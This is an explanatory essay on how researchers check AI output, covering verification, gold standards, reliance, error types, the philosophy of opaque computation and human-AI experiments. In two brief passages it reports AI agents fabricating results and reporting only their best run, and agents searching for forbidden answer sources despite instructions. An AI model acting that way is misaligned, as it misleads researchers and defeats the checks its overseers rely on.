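# How people check AI output in research, and what the checking does to the conclusions

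## From a machine's output to a research conclusion

Researchers in many fields now use AI systems for part of their work. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text and write text or code on request. A political scientist has a model sort thousands of speeches by topic, and a chemist has one pull measurements out of old papers. AI agents, which carry out many steps toward a goal on their own, can also run experiments and write up the results. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments through June 2026, cites one such system that wrote complete papers for roughly $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

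Kong and colleagues found that, at every stage of research they surveyed, AI systems can often produce plausible work faster than they can establish that it is correct. So a person usually checks the output before a finding is published, and the conclusion depends heavily on what that person compares the output with.

### What counts as correct

A label can be right in a way that a proof cannot, and the two call for different checks.

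| Output | A correct one... | A person can check it against... |
|---|---|---|
| Label (a category for a text, image or record) | matches the category that the coding rules assign | labels from people who apply the same rules, or an outside fact such as the author's party |
| Extracted data | gives the value, unit and conditions that stand in the source | the source document |
| Code | carries out the intended method | the written method, and test cases with known answers |
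| Analysis | follows from the data by defensible choices | the raw data, a plan written beforehand, other reasonable choices |
| Summary or evidence review | keeps the findings, conflicts and doubts of its sources | the sources, or an expert review of the same question |
| Citation | points to a real work that supports the sentence | the cited work, in the version cited |
| Proof | reaches the stated theorem by valid steps | the rules of logic, by hand or with a proof-checking program, and the original problem |
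| Whole paper | claims only what the work behind it supports | logs, code and data, or a fresh run |

An extracted number is easy to check against its source. Code is harder to check because a program that implements the wrong algorithm may still run without an error message. Kong and colleagues count this among the major failures in research code. Citations need more than one check. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release on the literature-review model OpenScholar, reports that GPT-4o, now an old model, made up citations around 78–90% of the time, while OpenScholar's citation accuracy was close to that of human experts. Even a real reference can mislead if the writer quotes the preprint and cites a journal version with different content.

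An analysis may have no single right answer to check against. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, a study described in the Russian article *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), had AI agents redo published astronomy. In one test the researchers fixed 12 variants of a calculation in advance, which differed in the objects selected, the patches of sky left out and a correction to the distance measurements. On the same dataset, the variants gave lengths from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years). One of the 12 matched the published value of about 2.70. A match like that could be luck, so it does not show that the agents had recovered the original reasoning. A mismatch would not refute the original paper either.

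Proofs have the firmest rules for checking, but applying them can be slow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had taken 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The body that awards the prize for solving it replied that the problem appeared to be solved but that its review would take time, according to La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor de que la IA* (2026).

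A whole paper combines all the other outputs, and its text may not show what went wrong in producing it. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues tested two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the agents made up results when experiments went badly, and also ran an experiment several times and reported only the best run. A reader of the manuscript would see one good result. To find the other runs, the reader would need provenance, the record that links a reported number or claim to the run, data or source it came from.

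### One small example, link by link

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the use of machine-made labels with the question of whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A model labels each sentence as economically left or right, and a statistical test compares the parties. The numbers that follow are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

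In a hypothetical sample of 200 sentences from each party, careful human readers would call 110 of the Conservative sentences (55%) and 90 of the Labour sentences (45%) right-wing. If the parties did not really differ, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance would be about 0.046. This probability, called the p-value, is just under 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result statistically significant.

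The first link is the output. Suppose the model misses 11 of the 110 right-wing Conservative sentences, perhaps because they are about thrift and duty and never mention tax, and labels everything else correctly. It is right on 389 of 400 sentences, or 97%. But the share of Conservative sentences labelled right-wing drops to 49.5% and the p-value rises to about 0.37, so the result is no longer statistically significant.

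The researcher then checks 20 randomly chosen sentences against the coding rules. There is about a 56% chance that the sample contains none of the 11 mistakes. If it does contain one, that mistake looks like an isolated slip, because one mistake can't show that the others are all on the Conservative side too. The researcher may also miss it. In a 2008 experiment, 607 reviewers read clinical trial papers containing planted errors, which are mistakes inserted to test whether a checker finds them. The reviewers caught 27%, according to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* This figure may understate their ability to find errors, because nobody had asked them to list every flaw, and a reviewer who finds one good reason to reject a paper may well stop there.

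Then the researcher has to interpret the result. A p-value of 0.37 means that these labels on these sentences show no clear difference between the parties. It does not show that the parties are alike. Someone who reads "no significant difference" as "no difference" makes a mistake that is separate from any errors in the labels.

In the published version, the sentence may become an even stronger claim, that British parties have converged on economics. According to Kong and colleagues, many of the most consequential failures happen at handoffs like this, where a sound result becomes a claim stronger than the data support.

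### Verification, validation and interpretation

Verification means checking one output against its source, its code, its data or a rule, for example by reading a manifesto sentence to confirm its label. Validation means finding out whether the output is good enough to support the conclusion drawn from it. In the example, validation fails even though almost every label passes verification, because the few errors all fall on one side of the comparison.

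Whether a model is accurate enough also depends on the conclusion it is used to support. If the true counts had been 140 and 60, the same model, still missing one right-wing Conservative sentence in ten, would have reported 126 and 60, and the Conservatives would clearly have remained the party further to the right. So it makes little sense to call a model "validated" without naming the use. Researchers usually estimate a model's errors with a validation sample, a random part of the data that people label or check independently.

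Interpretation means working out what a result means for the research question. Even if every label were correct, researchers would still need to judge whether manifesto sentences are a good guide to a party's position or only to what it chooses to publish.

A chemistry test shows how far apart verification and validation can lie. For *Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Cosmetic Chemistry* (2026), researchers asked language models to calculate the boiling points of five cosmetic ingredients by the Joback method, a formula that estimates the value from the structure of the molecule. Two of the ingredients, squalane and chlorphenesin, have no measured boiling point, so the "correct" answer was whatever the formula yields. A model that hit it would have followed the rule, which is verification. Whether the formula is right about squalane is another matter. (The models struggled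 with the rule itself, the large ones about as much as the small ones.)

Usage is not uniform. Kong and colleagues, for instance, apply "validation" to peer review and the revisions that follow it.

### The gold standard

Every check compares the output with a judgment or measurement treated as correct, called the gold standard. In the manifesto example, the gold standard is the set of labels that careful human readers would give. A gold standard may itself contain errors.

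How people build the standard matters a good deal. Where no objective label existed, Baumann and colleagues removed every item on which the human annotators disagreed and treated the rest as free of noise. Agreement on their tasks then averaged 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Removing disputed items is reasonable for an experiment that needs a fixed standard, but it excludes the sentences where a model's label is probably most open to question.

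In medicine, the standard for comparison is often a Cochrane review, an expert synthesis of the studies on one question. *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung, 2026) describes a test that compares AI-written conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews on about 9,110 questions. According to their logs, the agents searched for the Cochrane articles despite instructions not to. If a system has looked up the review, its agreement with that review is a poor measure of how well it weighs evidence.

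Published papers serve as standards too, but they often contain mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker over published AI papers and flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, more than half of them mathematical. Those flags are also machine output, and some will be false alarms. *LitMOF* (2025), a system that corrects a database of porous crystalline materials against the original papers, is designed to allow for errors in its standards. When a correction fails its check, the system has to pick the most likely cause from a list that includes a faulty reference structure and errors in the paper itself.

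### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, as when a researcher keeps the label "left" on a sentence that plainly calls for lower taxes on business. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a correct output, as when the researcher overrules the correct label "right" because the sentence sounds moderate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines the terms in much the same way. Only two of the 22 experiments involved people with expertise in the domain or in AI, so this literature is better evidence about novices than about researchers at work.

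Some experimenters define over-reliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person first answers correctly, then sees wrong advice and switches. This definition isolates the harm done by the advice, but it requires a first answer, which a researcher who opens a file of finished labels has usually not formed.

Accuracy alone cannot reveal either fault. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 two-way labels right. A person who accepts all 100 ends with 90 correct, having over-relied on the model for all ten wrong labels. Another person who fixes five of the wrong labels but changes five right ones to wrong also ends with 90. It is a separate question whether the person with AI does better than the person alone (augmentation), or better than either the person or the AI alone (synergy).

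### Four ways to get an effect wrong

Errors in labels matter for what they do to findings, and statisticians have names for the results. Baumann and colleagues define them by running the same regression twice, once on human labels and once on the model's:

logit P(*y* = 1) = α + β*x*

Here *y* is 1 if the sentence is right-wing, *x* indicates the party, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The coefficient β measures the gap between the parties. Comparing the two runs gives four kinds of error.

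- A Type I error is finding an effect that is absent: the human labels show no significant gap, and the model's labels do.
- A Type II error is missing an effect that is present, like the gap that disappeared with the 11 lost sentences.
- A Type S error is getting the sign wrong: both runs show a significant gap, but the model's labels put Labour to the right of the Conservatives.
- A Type M error is exaggerating the size of an effect: a gap of 10 percentage points comes out as 25.

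Baumann and colleagues extend the last term to cover any difference in size, including understatement. They also point out that the β from human labels is an estimate from a limited sample. So what they call a Type I error is a difference from the human-labelled result, and that result could sometimes be the wrong one.

The S and M errors come from *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014), which proposed that researchers with small, noisy studies estimate how often a significant result would have the wrong sign and how much it would overstate the effect. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that such calculations help neither to design studies nor to interpret them, and that testing against a smallest effect of interest is more coherent. This objection seems to apply less to machine-made labels, where researchers can count wrong signs directly by comparing the two regressions.

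### The boiling-point table

In 2026, Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, was using an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules when he noticed that its predictions consistently differed from the values in a widely used reference database that goes back more than 75 years. He assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original literature by hand, he found that the errors were in the database, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. The model's predictions also exposed a typo in an older paper and inaccurate measurements that modern reference works had carried over from century-old studies.

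His first assumption was sensible, as the cosmetics test suggests. But the disagreement alone showed only that the prediction and the table could not both be right. He settled the question with a third source, the original measurements, which he could reach because the table's values could be traced back to them. He had started the check to correct the machine, but it led to a correction in the gold standard instead.

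In a similar case, Qu, Kearsley and colleagues reported in 2022 on a boiling-point model built at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its predictions were typically within 6 kelvins of the recorded values, and it also exposed errors in its input data. A model that has learned the general pattern from many molecules will tend to make a prediction far from a badly recorded value, so a large discrepancy is a reason to check the original paper.

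It is harder to say how often such a miss is the table's fault, because Qazinform doesn't report how many of the disagreements were errors by Pios's model. The method also depends on the prediction and the table disagreeing. If a model has learned a table's mistake, the two agree and nobody checks.

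## What a human check can justify

Sebastian Pios could settle his disagreement with the boiling-point table because he had the original measurements to read. Researchers often have nothing comparable. A calculation may have more steps than anyone could read in a lifetime, and an image-labelling model may output labels without reasons. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what makes it reasonable to accept such results, first over a computer-assisted proof and later over large physics experiments and computer simulations.

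### Following every step

Mathematicians have traditionally held that a person must be able to follow the reasoning in a proof. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem challenged this view. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken later wrote that their unprecedented use of computers had dismayed some mathematicians.

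To prove the four colour theorem, Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They produced a list of 1,478 arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in that map. A computer then showed that none of them can appear in it, so no map needs five colours. The computer's part took more than 1,200 hours, according to Womack's *The Crucial Role of Proof* (1993). A person could check the construction of the list in a month or two, but the referees had to check the computer's part with another program.

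In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem meant changing the concept of proof. A traditional proof is convincing, can be written out in a formal system, and is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read and check all of it within a lifetime. Appel and Haken's proof is not surveyable. Tymoczko still accepted the theorem, but he thought people knew it partly by experiment, because their confidence rested on evidence that computers are reliable. He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary genius on Mars who justifies steps in his proofs by saying that he has verified them but the details are too long to give. Other Martians build on Simon's results because he has a good record, without seeing his reasons.

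In *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Secco and Pereira (2017) describe several replies to Tymoczko. Paul Teller objected that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. In Teller's view, a correct proof remains a proof even if nobody can follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that calculation has an empirical side whether a person or a machine does it. Swart (1980) defended the older view of mathematical truth but also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

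Teller seems right about the word "proof". His reply doesn't help much with the practical question, though, because someone who cannot follow a proof still needs a reason to think it is correct. The theorem's own history is more awkward for surveyability. A. B. Kempe published a proof in 1879 that was short enough for any mathematician to read, and it stood until P. J. Heawood found the gap in 1890. Appel recalled that when Haken's son presented the 1976 proof at Berkeley, the older listeners could not believe that a proof by computer was correct. The younger ones could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct. (Mathematicians have since confirmed the proof with a proof-checking program.)

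### Depending on other people

If people had to follow every step of the reasoning behind a belief to be justified in holding it, most of their beliefs would be unjustified. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) began with his own belief that smoking causes lung cancer, for which he had no evidence himself. He argued that such a belief is rational if the believer has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it. The believer's reasons then concern whether the other person is competent and has carried out the necessary inquiry.

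Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events involving charmed particles, and one group spent about 60 person-years analysing about a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig concluded that if the paper contains knowledge, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it or only the team as a whole knows it, and he left the choice to the reader.

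In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi accepts that experts depend on one another but rejects the claim that laypeople have no evidence. If Almassi is right, an expert's word can be evidence, which makes it easier to see how a reliable machine's output could be too.

But part of Hardwig's argument does not apply to machines. He held that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. The chain behind a number in the physics paper ends with people who examined the photographs, whereas the chain behind an image classifier's label ends with a developer who knows how the classifier did on test images but has probably never seen the image in question.

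Hardwig held that a layperson may reject an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues, and he expected the expert's peers to discover such behaviour. A classifier has no reputation to lose, and Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that the usual account of trust among scientists therefore fails for AI, because it depends on people who can answer for what they do. Journals and universities would probably hold the researcher who signs the paper responsible for the machine's output, but the signature is a reason to trust that output only if the researcher had grounds for accepting it.

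### Processes that nobody can follow

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called this difficulty epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that matter for justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they involve too many computations, done too quickly, for anyone to examine and justify each one.

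This also means that one of Hardwig's solutions doesn't work for large simulations. The 99 physicists could divide the work so that somebody understood each part, but no group of people could follow all of a large simulation, even by dividing it up.

The definition is too demanding. Few people who trust a digital thermometer could describe its circuits, and Humphreys noted a long-standing dispute over whether the user of an instrument needs to know what happens between input and output. He also allowed that the relevant elements vary with the kind of process, and that two mathematicians may disagree about whether a step in a proof is relevant. Other philosophers have argued that opacity comes in degrees and that researchers can reduce it. Calling a process opaque therefore gives a researcher a reason to look for other grounds for believing the result, without ruling out that such grounds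 exist.

### Reliability without an explanation

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computational process produced it, even if the person cannot follow the process.

A good track record is one of several things that can show a program is reliable. Durán and Formanek also count tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and fits real measurements, tests of whether the result survives changes to the model, and the knowledge of the experts who build and use it. They wrote about simulations, and Durán later extended the view to algorithms in general, as an alternative to demanding that their inner workings be transparent.

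Humphreys objected that an error can be statistically insignificant and still serious. A face-recognition program might almost always identify the right suspect but once pick out an innocent person. He thought one such error could justify no longer calling the program reliable. Durán defends reliabilism against this objection. The simplest answer seems to be that the error barely changes the program's average accuracy, but that average accuracy is a poor basis for accusing anyone. The police would need separate evidence in each case, however high the average was.

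A process can also be reliable without the user having any reason to think so. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* considers people who must answer for decisions based on a system's results. They have to justify believing the results and cannot simply assume they are correct. A researcher facing a sceptical reviewer is in much the same position.

### A classifier that is right 95% of the time

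Suppose an ecologist wants to know whether leopards are more common in a northern forest than in a southern one. She has 10,000 photographs from automatic cameras in each forest, and a classifier that marks the photographs that contain leopards. The classifier correctly labeled 95% of the developer's test photographs, but it cannot produce explanations for its labels.

The rest of the numbers are also invented. Leopards appear in 200 of the northern photographs and 100 of the southern ones, and the classifier is wrong on 5% of the photographs with leopards and 5% of those without. It therefore marks 680 northern photographs as having leopards (190 correctly and 490 false alarms) and 590 southern ones (95 correctly and 495 false alarms). The true ratio of northern to southern leopard photographs is two to one, but the classifier's counts give about 1.15 to one.

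The ecologist can't survey the classifier's reasoning, because there is no argument to read. Teller's defence of the four-colour proof doesn't help her, because the program used in that proof applied rules that mathematicians had already justified, whereas nobody has shown that the classifier's calculations must pick out leopards. She can check the photographs herself, which at five seconds each would take about 28 hours for all 20,000 and less than two for the 1,270 marked ones. If she can recognise a leopard, checking only the marked photographs removes the false alarms and restores the two-to-one ratio, but she would still miss the 15 leopard photographs that the classifier didn't mark.

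An ecologist who follows Hardwig would ask about the people behind a leopard classifier. She would ask who labelled the training photographs, whether they could tell a leopard from other spotted cats, and whether the developer gains from advertising a high accuracy figure. She might also ask other ecologists whether they have used the classifier in similar forests. Finally, she would ask who will take responsibility for the published count.

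Following Humphreys's definition, she would list the elements that matter and find out which she can know. She cannot trace what every number inside the classifier contributes, but she can find out where the training photographs came from. If most of the leopard photographs were taken at night, the classifier may be responding to darkness. She could test this by blanking out the animal and seeing whether the label changes.

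A computational reliabilist would have her test whether the 95% holds for these forests and cameras. She would label a random sample from each forest and count the missed leopards separately from the false alarms. The samples have to be large, since 500 photographs from the south would contain only about five with leopards. She could also check whether a second classifier gives the same difference between the forests, and ask leopard specialists whether the difference is plausible.

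If she cannot look at everything, the labelled samples are the most useful of these checks for her question, because they measure the errors that distort the comparison. Asking about the training photographs can help her explain those errors and judge whether they are likely to return when someone installs new cameras. She can do both even if the classifier gives no reasons for its labels.

### Illusions of understanding

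Even if the ecologist now has the right counts, she still has to work out why leopards are rarer in the south. Hardwig raised an extreme version of this problem when he asked whether he could know, on a physicist's word, that a quark is a fundamental particle without understanding what that means.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett described four roles that scientists imagine for AI: searching the literature and proposing hypotheses, standing in for sources of data such as human participants, analysing large datasets, and judging papers. In each role, AI seems to make up for human limits such as bias and lack of time. Messeri and Crockett argued that this appeal can lead scientists to trust the tools too much and to mistake the tools' output for their own understanding.

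They identified three illusions. Under an *illusion of explanatory depth*, scientists believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do. If the ecologist's model predicts leopard sightings from maps of roads and vegetation, she might conclude that she knows why the animals avoid the south. Under an *illusion of exploratory breadth*, scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. She might compare dozens of explanations involving features that show up on maps and never consider disease. Under an *illusion of objectivity*, scientists believe a tool has no standpoint, or represents all standpoints, although its training data and design reflect the choices of particular people.

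The psychological evidence behind the argument comes largely from studies that did not involve AI. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips, lower after trying to explain how they work. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil found in 2015 that people who had just searched the internet for explanations thought they could better answer unrelated questions. These experiments make the illusion of explanatory depth plausible, but they do not measure how often trained scientists fall into it when they use AI in their own field.

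The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that how much a model helps people understand a phenomenon depends mainly on the evidence linking the two, and much less on whether people can see inside the model. For the ecologist, that evidence might be fieldwork showing that leopards do turn back at roads. Messeri and Crockett could accept this, because they worry about researchers who feel no need to do the fieldwork.

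Later studies have tested parts of the argument. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% reduction in the range of topics studied. This fits the worry about breadth, but the study cannot show an illusion because it did not measure whether the scientists noticed the narrowing. Scientists who take up AI may also have worked on different topics to begin with.

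Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, came closer to measuring a mistaken belief. In their study, 246 people used AI on 20 logic problems from a law-school entrance test and overestimated their scores by about four points. But a person can misjudge a test score without misjudging their understanding of something. A more direct test would have scientists rate their understanding of an AI-assisted finding in their own field, explain it without the tool, and then rate their understanding again.

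## How studies measure whether people and AI together reach better conclusions

To test whether checking an AI system's output improves the result, experimenters give people tasks with known answers and compare how well they do with and without the AI. Most of the tasks are single judgments, such as whether a hotel review is fake. They are much simpler than research, but they can show where people improve on an AI's answers and where they make them worse.

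### People alone, AI alone and both together

The most informative experiments compare people doing a task alone, the AI doing it alone, and people doing it with the AI. The experimenters assign people at random to work with or without the AI, because those who volunteered to use it might be more skilled or more enthusiastic than the rest.

Augmentation and synergy are comparisons between the average performance of the person alone (H), the AI alone (AI) and the two together (HAI). In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) define augmentation as HAI > H, meaning the combination outperforms the person alone, and synergy as HAI > max(H, AI), meaning it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

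An experiment that doesn't test the AI alone can show that people do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not that the two together do better than either alone (synergy). It can't show whether the people improved the AI's answers or made them worse.

The relevant comparison depends on the available alternatives. If a journal requires a person to judge every case, using the AI alone is not an option, so the relevant standard is augmentation, meaning whether a person with AI does better than a person alone. A laboratory deciding whether to pay someone to check 20,000 AI labels needs to know whether the checked labels are better than the unchecked ones.

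### Help and harm in 100 letters

Suppose a historian has to decide which of 100 unsigned letters a particular author wrote. For each letter, she writes down her own answer, sees the AI's, and then gives a final answer.

| | Right on the 80 letters the AI gets right | Right on the 20 letters the AI gets wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Historian alone | 58 | 12 | 70 |
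| Historian with the AI | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| Change in the historian's score | +14 | −8 | +6 |

The historian scores six more with the AI than she does alone, which is augmentation. There is no synergy, because the AI alone scores four more than the two together.

The historian's gain of six is the difference between two larger effects, which the averages of 70 and 76 don't show. The AI helped her on 14 letters and harmed her on eight. She corrected four of the AI's 20 errors but replaced eight of its correct answers with wrong ones.

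Accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose each of the four errors the historian corrected would have done ten times as much damage as an ordinary error. The AI alone would then cause 56 units of damage (four errors at ten units and 16 at one), while the historian with the AI would cause 24, less than half as much, even though she makes more errors.

According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee of the paper by Vaccaro and her coauthors argued that people supervise AI in high-stakes work mainly to prevent rare, serious errors, and that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. In reply, the researchers added a passage proposing measures that weight errors by severity. Their averages still don't account for severity, because many of the experiments they pooled had recorded only overall accuracy.

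### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why someone might accept wrong advice. The person may be unable to tell it from right advice, or may be too willing to accept any advice. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well someone can tell right advice from wrong. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence in the two kinds of case. The *response criterion* is how much evidence the person requires before accepting advice.

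For AI advice, saying yes means switching to the AI's answer. The hit rate is how often people switch when the AI is right and they were wrong, and the false-alarm rate is how often they switch when the AI is wrong and they were right. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative *c* means the person leans toward accepting.

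If the historian never abandons an answer that the AI shares, she and the AI disagree on 34 letters. The AI is right on 22 of them, and she switches to its answer on 14 (64%). It is wrong on the other 12, and she switches on 8 (67%). Her d′ is therefore about −0.08, which means she cannot tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. Her *c* is about −0.39, which means she tends to take the advice.

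She still gains, because the AI is right in most of their disagreements. If she had accepted a share *r* of its advice at random, she would have scored about 70 + 10*r*, so she would have done best by accepting all of it. Warning her that the AI makes mistakes would probably lower her score if it made her more reluctant to switch but no better at judging when to. If she had always known when to switch, she would have scored 92, missing only the eight letters that she and the AI both got wrong.

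*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models advice-taking in this way, compares it with having the person and the AI answer separately and a second person settle their disagreements. If the second person were right on 70% of the 34 disputed letters, the total would be about 82, just above the AI alone. The 70% figure is optimistic, since disputed letters are probably harder than average, but the example shows that a disappointing result for one way of combining people and AI may not apply to another.

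The AI's confidence can help too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives cases in which people do better with a less accurate AI because its confidence better indicates when it is wrong. Suppose another AI is right on 75 of 100 letters but marks 25 of its answers as doubtful, including 20 of its 25 errors. The historian follows its unmarked answers, 70 of which are right, and judges the marked letters herself. If she gets 60% of those right, she adds 15 correct answers, for a total of 85.

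These measures need a lot of data. The false-alarm rate here is based on only 12 letters, so one more switch would change it by eight percentage points. If she had never switched, the rate would have been zero and *z* would have been infinite. Researchers commonly replace a rate of zero with half a case divided by the number of cases, as in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022). Asking people for a first answer can also change their behaviour, since they may stick to an answer they have written down. Using a separate group that works alone avoids this problem, but then the experimenter cannot count who switched.

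### Planted errors, blind raters and answer keys

Experimenters can directly measure how well people check AI output by planting errors, such as ten in a file of code, and counting how many each person finds. They plant the errors because nobody knows how many a person missed in a real file. However, planted errors may be cruder than the ones an AI makes, and people who suspect a test may look harder than they would at work. Experimenters also have to count how often people flag correct lines, because someone who marks every line as suspicious will find all ten errors.

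Some outputs, such as a summary or a research plan, have no answer key. Experts can rate them without knowing which arm of the study produced them, so that their opinion of AI does not affect the score. Blinding fails if the AI's style gives it away, which experimenters can test by asking the raters to guess the arm. Even when blinding works, raters may reward good prose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or length without improving the ability the researchers meant to measure.

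Where a gold standard exists, experimenters can count correct answers instead, but errors in the standard limit what they can detect. If the answer key names the wrong author for five of the historian's 100 letters, someone who identifies every author correctly will score 95. The errors can also favour one arm of the study. An answer key written by people who had seen the AI's answers will tend to overstate the AI's accuracy, and one written by historians with the same training as the participants may repeat the participants' mistakes.

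### What can spoil the comparison

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but several things can still distort the result or limit where it applies.

A company may update its model halfway through an experiment. If the experimenters test people alone in March and people with the AI in June, they cannot separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed. If they test both groups over the same period, the comparison is still fair, but the result averages over two versions of the model. The guidelines recommend using the same model version throughout.

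*People in the control group use AI anyway.* Suppose a third of the people who are supposed to work alone secretly use a chatbot and get the historian's full gain of six points. The control group's average rises from 70 to 72, so the measured benefit is four points instead of the true six.

Studies that test novices, such as students, in place of experts don't show whether AI would help or hurt the experts. An AI that is right 80% of the time can easily help someone who is right 55% of the time. An expert who is right 90% of the time has less to gain from it and more to lose, but may also be better at spotting its errors.

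The task in these studies is short. Someone who judges 30 images in one sitting has little time to learn where the AI fails, but over a year of using the same tool they may learn its weaknesses, or may stop checking its output.

A study participant who is paid the same for right and wrong answers has little reason to check the AI's output. A researcher whose name will be on the paper has more reason to check, although a deadline can lead them to check less.

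Some experiments measure speed, which is easy to record, but an AI can save a lot of time while making the work worse. In a randomized experiment for *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers, with and without an AI agent. They finished faster and recovered better from obstacles with the agent. But the reproductions had no answer key, so the researchers could not assess whether the results were correct. The participants were also coauthors of the study and knew when they were using the agent, so their expectations may have affected how they worked.

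### Putting different experiments on one scale

One experiment may measure the percentage of correct diagnoses and another the error in predicted house prices. To combine them, researchers often use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples:

*g* = (mean₁ − mean₂) / *s* × [1 − 3 / (4(*n*₁ + *n*₂) − 9)]

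Here *s* is the standard deviation pooled across the two groups, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in them. Suppose 20 historians working alone average 70, 20 others working with the AI average 76, and the standard deviation within each group is 10. Then *g* is 0.6 × 0.98, or about 0.59. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The same gain of six would give a *g* of only 0.29 if the historians' scores were twice as spread out. So a given *g* does not correspond to a fixed number of extra correct answers.

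### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used this scale to combine 370 effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI showed augmentation without synergy, as the historian did. They did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

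On average, the combinations did somewhat better than the AI alone (*g* = 0.30, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.62), although that difference could be chance. The negative figure comes from comparing the combination with whichever did better alone in each experiment, which was sometimes the AI and sometimes the person. This standard is demanding, and it is slightly unfair to the combination in small experiments, where the higher of two measured averages is more likely to be higher partly by luck.

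Who was better alone made a large difference. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both, show the contrast:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
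| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. A simpler explanation is also possible. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision. Someone who is better than the AI can do better than either would alone by mostly keeping their own answers and taking a little good advice. But a person who is worse than the AI has to give up many of their own answers just to match it, and people may be slow to do that even when they can recognise good advice.

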